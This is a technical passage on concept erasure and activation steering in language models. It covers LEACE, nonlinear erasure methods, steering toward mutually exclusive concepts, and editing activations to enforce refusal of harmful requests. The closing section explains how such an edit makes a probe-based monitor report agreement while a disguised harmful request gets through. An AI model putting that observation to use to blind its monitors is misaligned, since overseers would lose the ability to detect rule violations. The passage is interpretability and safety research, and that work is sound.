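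They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. In LLaMA-30B, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62. The model evidently relies on the part-of-speech directions. The experiment doesn't show whether it relies on the labels being mutually exclusive, because the erasure removed the labels and their arrangement together.

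Often someone wants to erase one concept and keep a rival. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this forces a choice. They study two associated labels, a task to keep and an attribute to hide, and show that three things cannot all hold:

- Linear probes cannot read the attribute overall.
- Linear probes cannot read the attribute among examples with the same task label.
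- Linear probes can still read the task.

Their theorem assumes that all four combinations of the two labels occur, which strict exclusion rules out, but a similar argument works with one combination missing. Let English be the task and French the attribute, and let m₁ be the average erased activation for English texts and m₀ the average for all others. If probes cannot distinguish French from German among the non-English texts, then French and German texts both average m₀. If probes also cannot detect French among all the texts, m₀ must equal the average of English and German texts together, which is a mixture of m₁ and m₀. This requires m₁ = m₀, so probes cannot detect English either.

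In the triangle, LEACE did not satisfy the second property, since French and German remained distinct. A variant proposed by He and colleagues satisfies the second property but not the first. It would merge French with German and leave English separate, so that the activations reveal nothing about French beyond what "not English" implies.

Knowing whether a text is English can reveal a lot about whether it is French. With three equally common languages, that knowledge alone is enough to rank French texts above others with an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC is 0.56 with ten equally common languages. It is 1 with two, because "not English" then means "French", so no erasure can hide one label while keeping the other.

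He et al. tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four vision models. In every model, the hidden attribute remained readable among images with the same task label. An overall test understated this leak, especially when the attribute and the label were strongly associated. On chest X-rays, they tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. An attacker who read the erased activations without the diagnosis did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone, which suggests that the erasure worked, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An audit that trains one probe on all the data could miss the same kind of leak between mutually exclusive concepts.

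### Nonlinear erasure and its price

A stronger form of erasure would prevent any reader, linear or not, from recovering the concept. One early approach computes nonlinear features of an activation and erases the concept linearly from those. For the four activations above, one could add the product x₁x₂ as a third feature and then delete it, but a reader that still has x₁ and x₂ can multiply them again. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found a similar weakness in practice, as protection against one kind of nonlinear classifier did not carry over to others. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the problem largely open.

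In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance after the best earlier erasure method, across three datasets. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks, each of which reduces the statistical dependence between the activations and the concept a little further. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy to near chance but also removed some other information.

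In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced that loss of other information. They train an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept, and a decoder that rebuilds the original activation from that output and the concept's value. The reconstruction gets worse if the encoder discards more than it needs to. The table shows how well classifiers could still predict professions from biographies at matched levels of gender erasure.

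| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

A gender accuracy of 56% is roughly chance here, so the erasure from LLaMA was less complete than the others.

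The damage from erasure depends partly on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that when their method could use the profession labels, full erasure from DeepSeek's activations did only mild damage, and they conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned. They also found that erasure did more damage when the data paired the concept unevenly with the task. Exclusion is the extreme case of uneven pairing, because one combination never occurs.

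Some of this information loss is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that perfect erasure can preserve no more information than the activation still provides once the concept is known. The proof assumes finitely many possible activations, none of which occurs both with and without the concept. The four activations satisfy these assumptions. They carry two bits, and knowing whether exactly one coordinate is positive provides one of them, so erasure can preserve at most one bit. Keeping x₁ and discarding x₂ reaches that limit. In the safety case, perfectly erasing "this reply breaks the rule" could preserve whether the request was harmful or whether the model refused, but not both.

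For three equally common languages, at most two thirds of a bit of information about the language can remain after erasing French. Reaching this limit requires leaving English and German texts where they are and moving each French text at random to the English or German corner. A text's corner is then independent of whether the text was French. A non-random rule would have to send all three languages to the same point, which would remove all information about the language. So erasing one language while keeping the others distinguishable requires representing its texts as if they were in the other languages.

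The guarantees of Simai and colleagues have the same problem. They assume that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the erased concept, and they acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation otherwise conflict. The assumption fails if the erased concept is "French" and the rest includes "English". In their simulation, slight dependence did only slight damage, but exclusion also makes some combinations impossible. To switch "French" on for an English text while keeping everything else, the decoder would have to build an activation for a text that is wholly English and wholly French. Treating "language" as one concept with three values removes the problem, because switching on French then replaces English.

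### Adding a vector

If v is the steering vector for concept A and w is the probe direction for concept B, adding t copies of v changes the probe's output by t(w·v). Steering towards A therefore lowers the probe's output for B only if w·v is negative. If w·v is zero, the output stays the same, even if A and B are mutually exclusive throughout the model's training data.

This product is the right quantity to check because it stays the same under a change of coordinates, while the cosine between two steering vectors can change, as Yao and colleagues explain. Lee and colleagues note that one theory defines an inner product that unites probes with steering vectors, but its proofs cover only a model's last layer.

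Even a negative product may not be enough. Suppose each concept has one unit vector, used for both probing and steering, and each probe has a threshold of 0.2. We then add increasing amounts of A's vector to B's typical activation.

| Angle between A and B | A's probe fires once t exceeds | B's probe stops once t reaches | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.2 | never | for every t above 0.2 |
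| 120° | 0.7 | 1.6 | between 0.7 and 1.6 |
| 150° | 1.07 | 0.92 | never on this path |
| 180° | 1.2 | 0.8 | never |

At 120°, the angle between class directions when three classes form an equilateral triangle, moderate steering breaks the exclusion and stronger steering restores it. With these thresholds, the steering path no longer crosses the overlap once the angle reaches about 143°.

Adding a vector can turn a concept into its exact opposite, but erasing the direction they share removes both, because erasure ignores which way the direction points. If "true" is at 1 and "false" is at −1, adding 2 turns false into true, while erasing the direction moves both to 0. Yao and colleagues point out that Arditi and colleagues used both operations on the same "refusal direction" and treated the results as evidence for the same thing.

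With a softmax readout, raising the score for one language automatically lowers the probabilities of the others. For example, if a model gives French a probability of 20%, English 50% and German 30%, and steering raises only the score for French by 3, French rises to 83%, English falls to 10% and German falls to 6%. The ratio of English to German stays at five to three because softmax scales both down by the same factor.

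This exclusion applies only to the choice among classes at one step. The part of the activation that stored English may be intact, in which case a separate English probe would still fire. A language model also generates text one token at a time, so it can produce a French word and then an English one, and the finished text can mix languages even though each step produces a word from only one.

### Asking for two rivals at once

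What happens if someone steers towards two exclusive concepts together? For three classes at the corners of a triangle centred on the origin, the three vectors add up to zero, so

v_A + v_B = −v_C

Steering towards A and B is the same as steering away from C. Starting from the centre, the scores become 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, which softmax turns into 45%, 45% and 10%. With steering vectors five times as long, the result is 50%, 50% and 0.03%. A and B end up tied, which in a belief simplex means uncertainty about which one holds. If there are only two classes, the vectors cancel and steering towards both does nothing.

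Separate probes for A and B both fire at −v_C, so a monitor would report both concepts while the output was choosing between them.

Some methods replace the sum with a logical operation. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, describe each concept by a matrix called a *conceptor*, which keeps the directions in which the concept's activations are large and shrinks the rest. If R is the average of xxᵀ over those activations and α is an adjustable strength, the conceptor is

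C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

The negation of a conceptor C is I − C. The conceptor for "A and B" is (C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, or its limit when an inverse doesn't exist. It roughly keeps the directions that A and B share. OR can be built from NOT and AND. Postmus and Abreu report that combining conceptors this way worked better on a set of tasks than adding steering vectors together.

These operations follow the rules of logic only in part. An activation x and its opposite −x give the same xxᵀ, so if "true" and "false" sit at opposite ends of an axis, they have the same conceptor. "True and false" is then hardly different from "true": if each conceptor keeps 90% of an activation's length along the axis, their AND keeps 82%. If three languages sit at the corners of a triangle, "English and French" keeps nothing, because the two concepts share no direction. An empty result doesn't show that two concepts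 are mutually exclusive, though, since "French and question" would also keep nothing if each had only one direction. "English or French" keeps the whole plane of the triangle, including German.

*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains a nonlinear classifier on activations and steers along its gradient, the direction in which the classifier's scores for the requested concepts rise fastest. If the requested concepts A and B are mutually exclusive, the result would depend on the classifier's output layer. With a single softmax over the concepts, raising both probabilities equally can bring each to at most one half, which is again a tie. With a separate yes-or-no output for each concept, the gradient could lead to a region where both outputs are high.

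Simai and colleagues' decoder can also be used for steering, since it can rebuild an activation with a different value of the concept. They used it to make the model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. They compared methods at settings where the text stayed about equally close to the prompt's topic, and also measured *perplexity*, which is lower for text to which the original model assigns higher probability.

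| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| Matching the average activations | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| Adding a vector | 0.076 | 4.03 |
| Decoder | 0.074 | 3.81 |

At this strength, the decoder outperformed simple addition mostly in fluency. "Toxic" and "non-toxic" are two values of one concept here, so the decoder could not have been given both as targets.

None of these experiments measured exclusion directly. A direct test would steer towards one concept and measure an unsteered rival. For example, one could steer towards French, read a separately trained English probe, and compare its change with that of a probe for a compatible concept such as "question". If the English probe's output fell and the "question" probe's did not, the model's geometry would encode some of the exclusion. Counting how often the English and French probes fired together during steering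 would show where exclusion failed.

### Editing activations to enforce a rule

One could also try to steer a model to obey an exclusion that it sometimes violates. Let x₁ be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let x₂ be 1 if the model is about to refuse and −1 if it is about to comply. The rule "refuse if and only if the request is harmful" allows only (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Adding a fixed vector cannot enforce this rule. The vector (0, 2) turns compliance with a harmful request, (1, −1), into a refusal, but it does the same to compliance with a harmless request. The opposite vector, (0, −2), turns refusal of a harmful request into compliance.

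A linear edit can enforce it, by overwriting the refusal coordinate with the harmfulness coordinate:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₁)

Every result obeys the rule, wherever the activation started. LEACE would never make this edit, because it sees no difference in averages to remove.

The weaker rule, which forbids only compliance with harmful requests, is harder to enforce cleanly. The edit should move only (1, −1), the point where the model complies with a harmful request, and leave the other three points unchanged. A linear edit can't do this, even with a constant shift, because if it leaves three corners of a square unchanged, it leaves every point in the plane unchanged. The edit therefore has to be nonlinear, such as replacing x₂ with the larger of x₁ and x₂, or adding a refusal vector only when the harmfulness reading is high. For readouts, the weaker rule is the easier one, since a linear probe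 can detect violations of it on such tidy data but can't detect violations of the stronger rule.

Both edits depend on the harmfulness reading being correct. If a disguised harmful request gets a harmless reading, copying that reading into the refusal coordinate makes the model comply, even if it would otherwise have refused. A monitor that compares the two coordinates afterwards will find that they agree, because the edit has also perfectly erased the concept "this reply breaks the rule".
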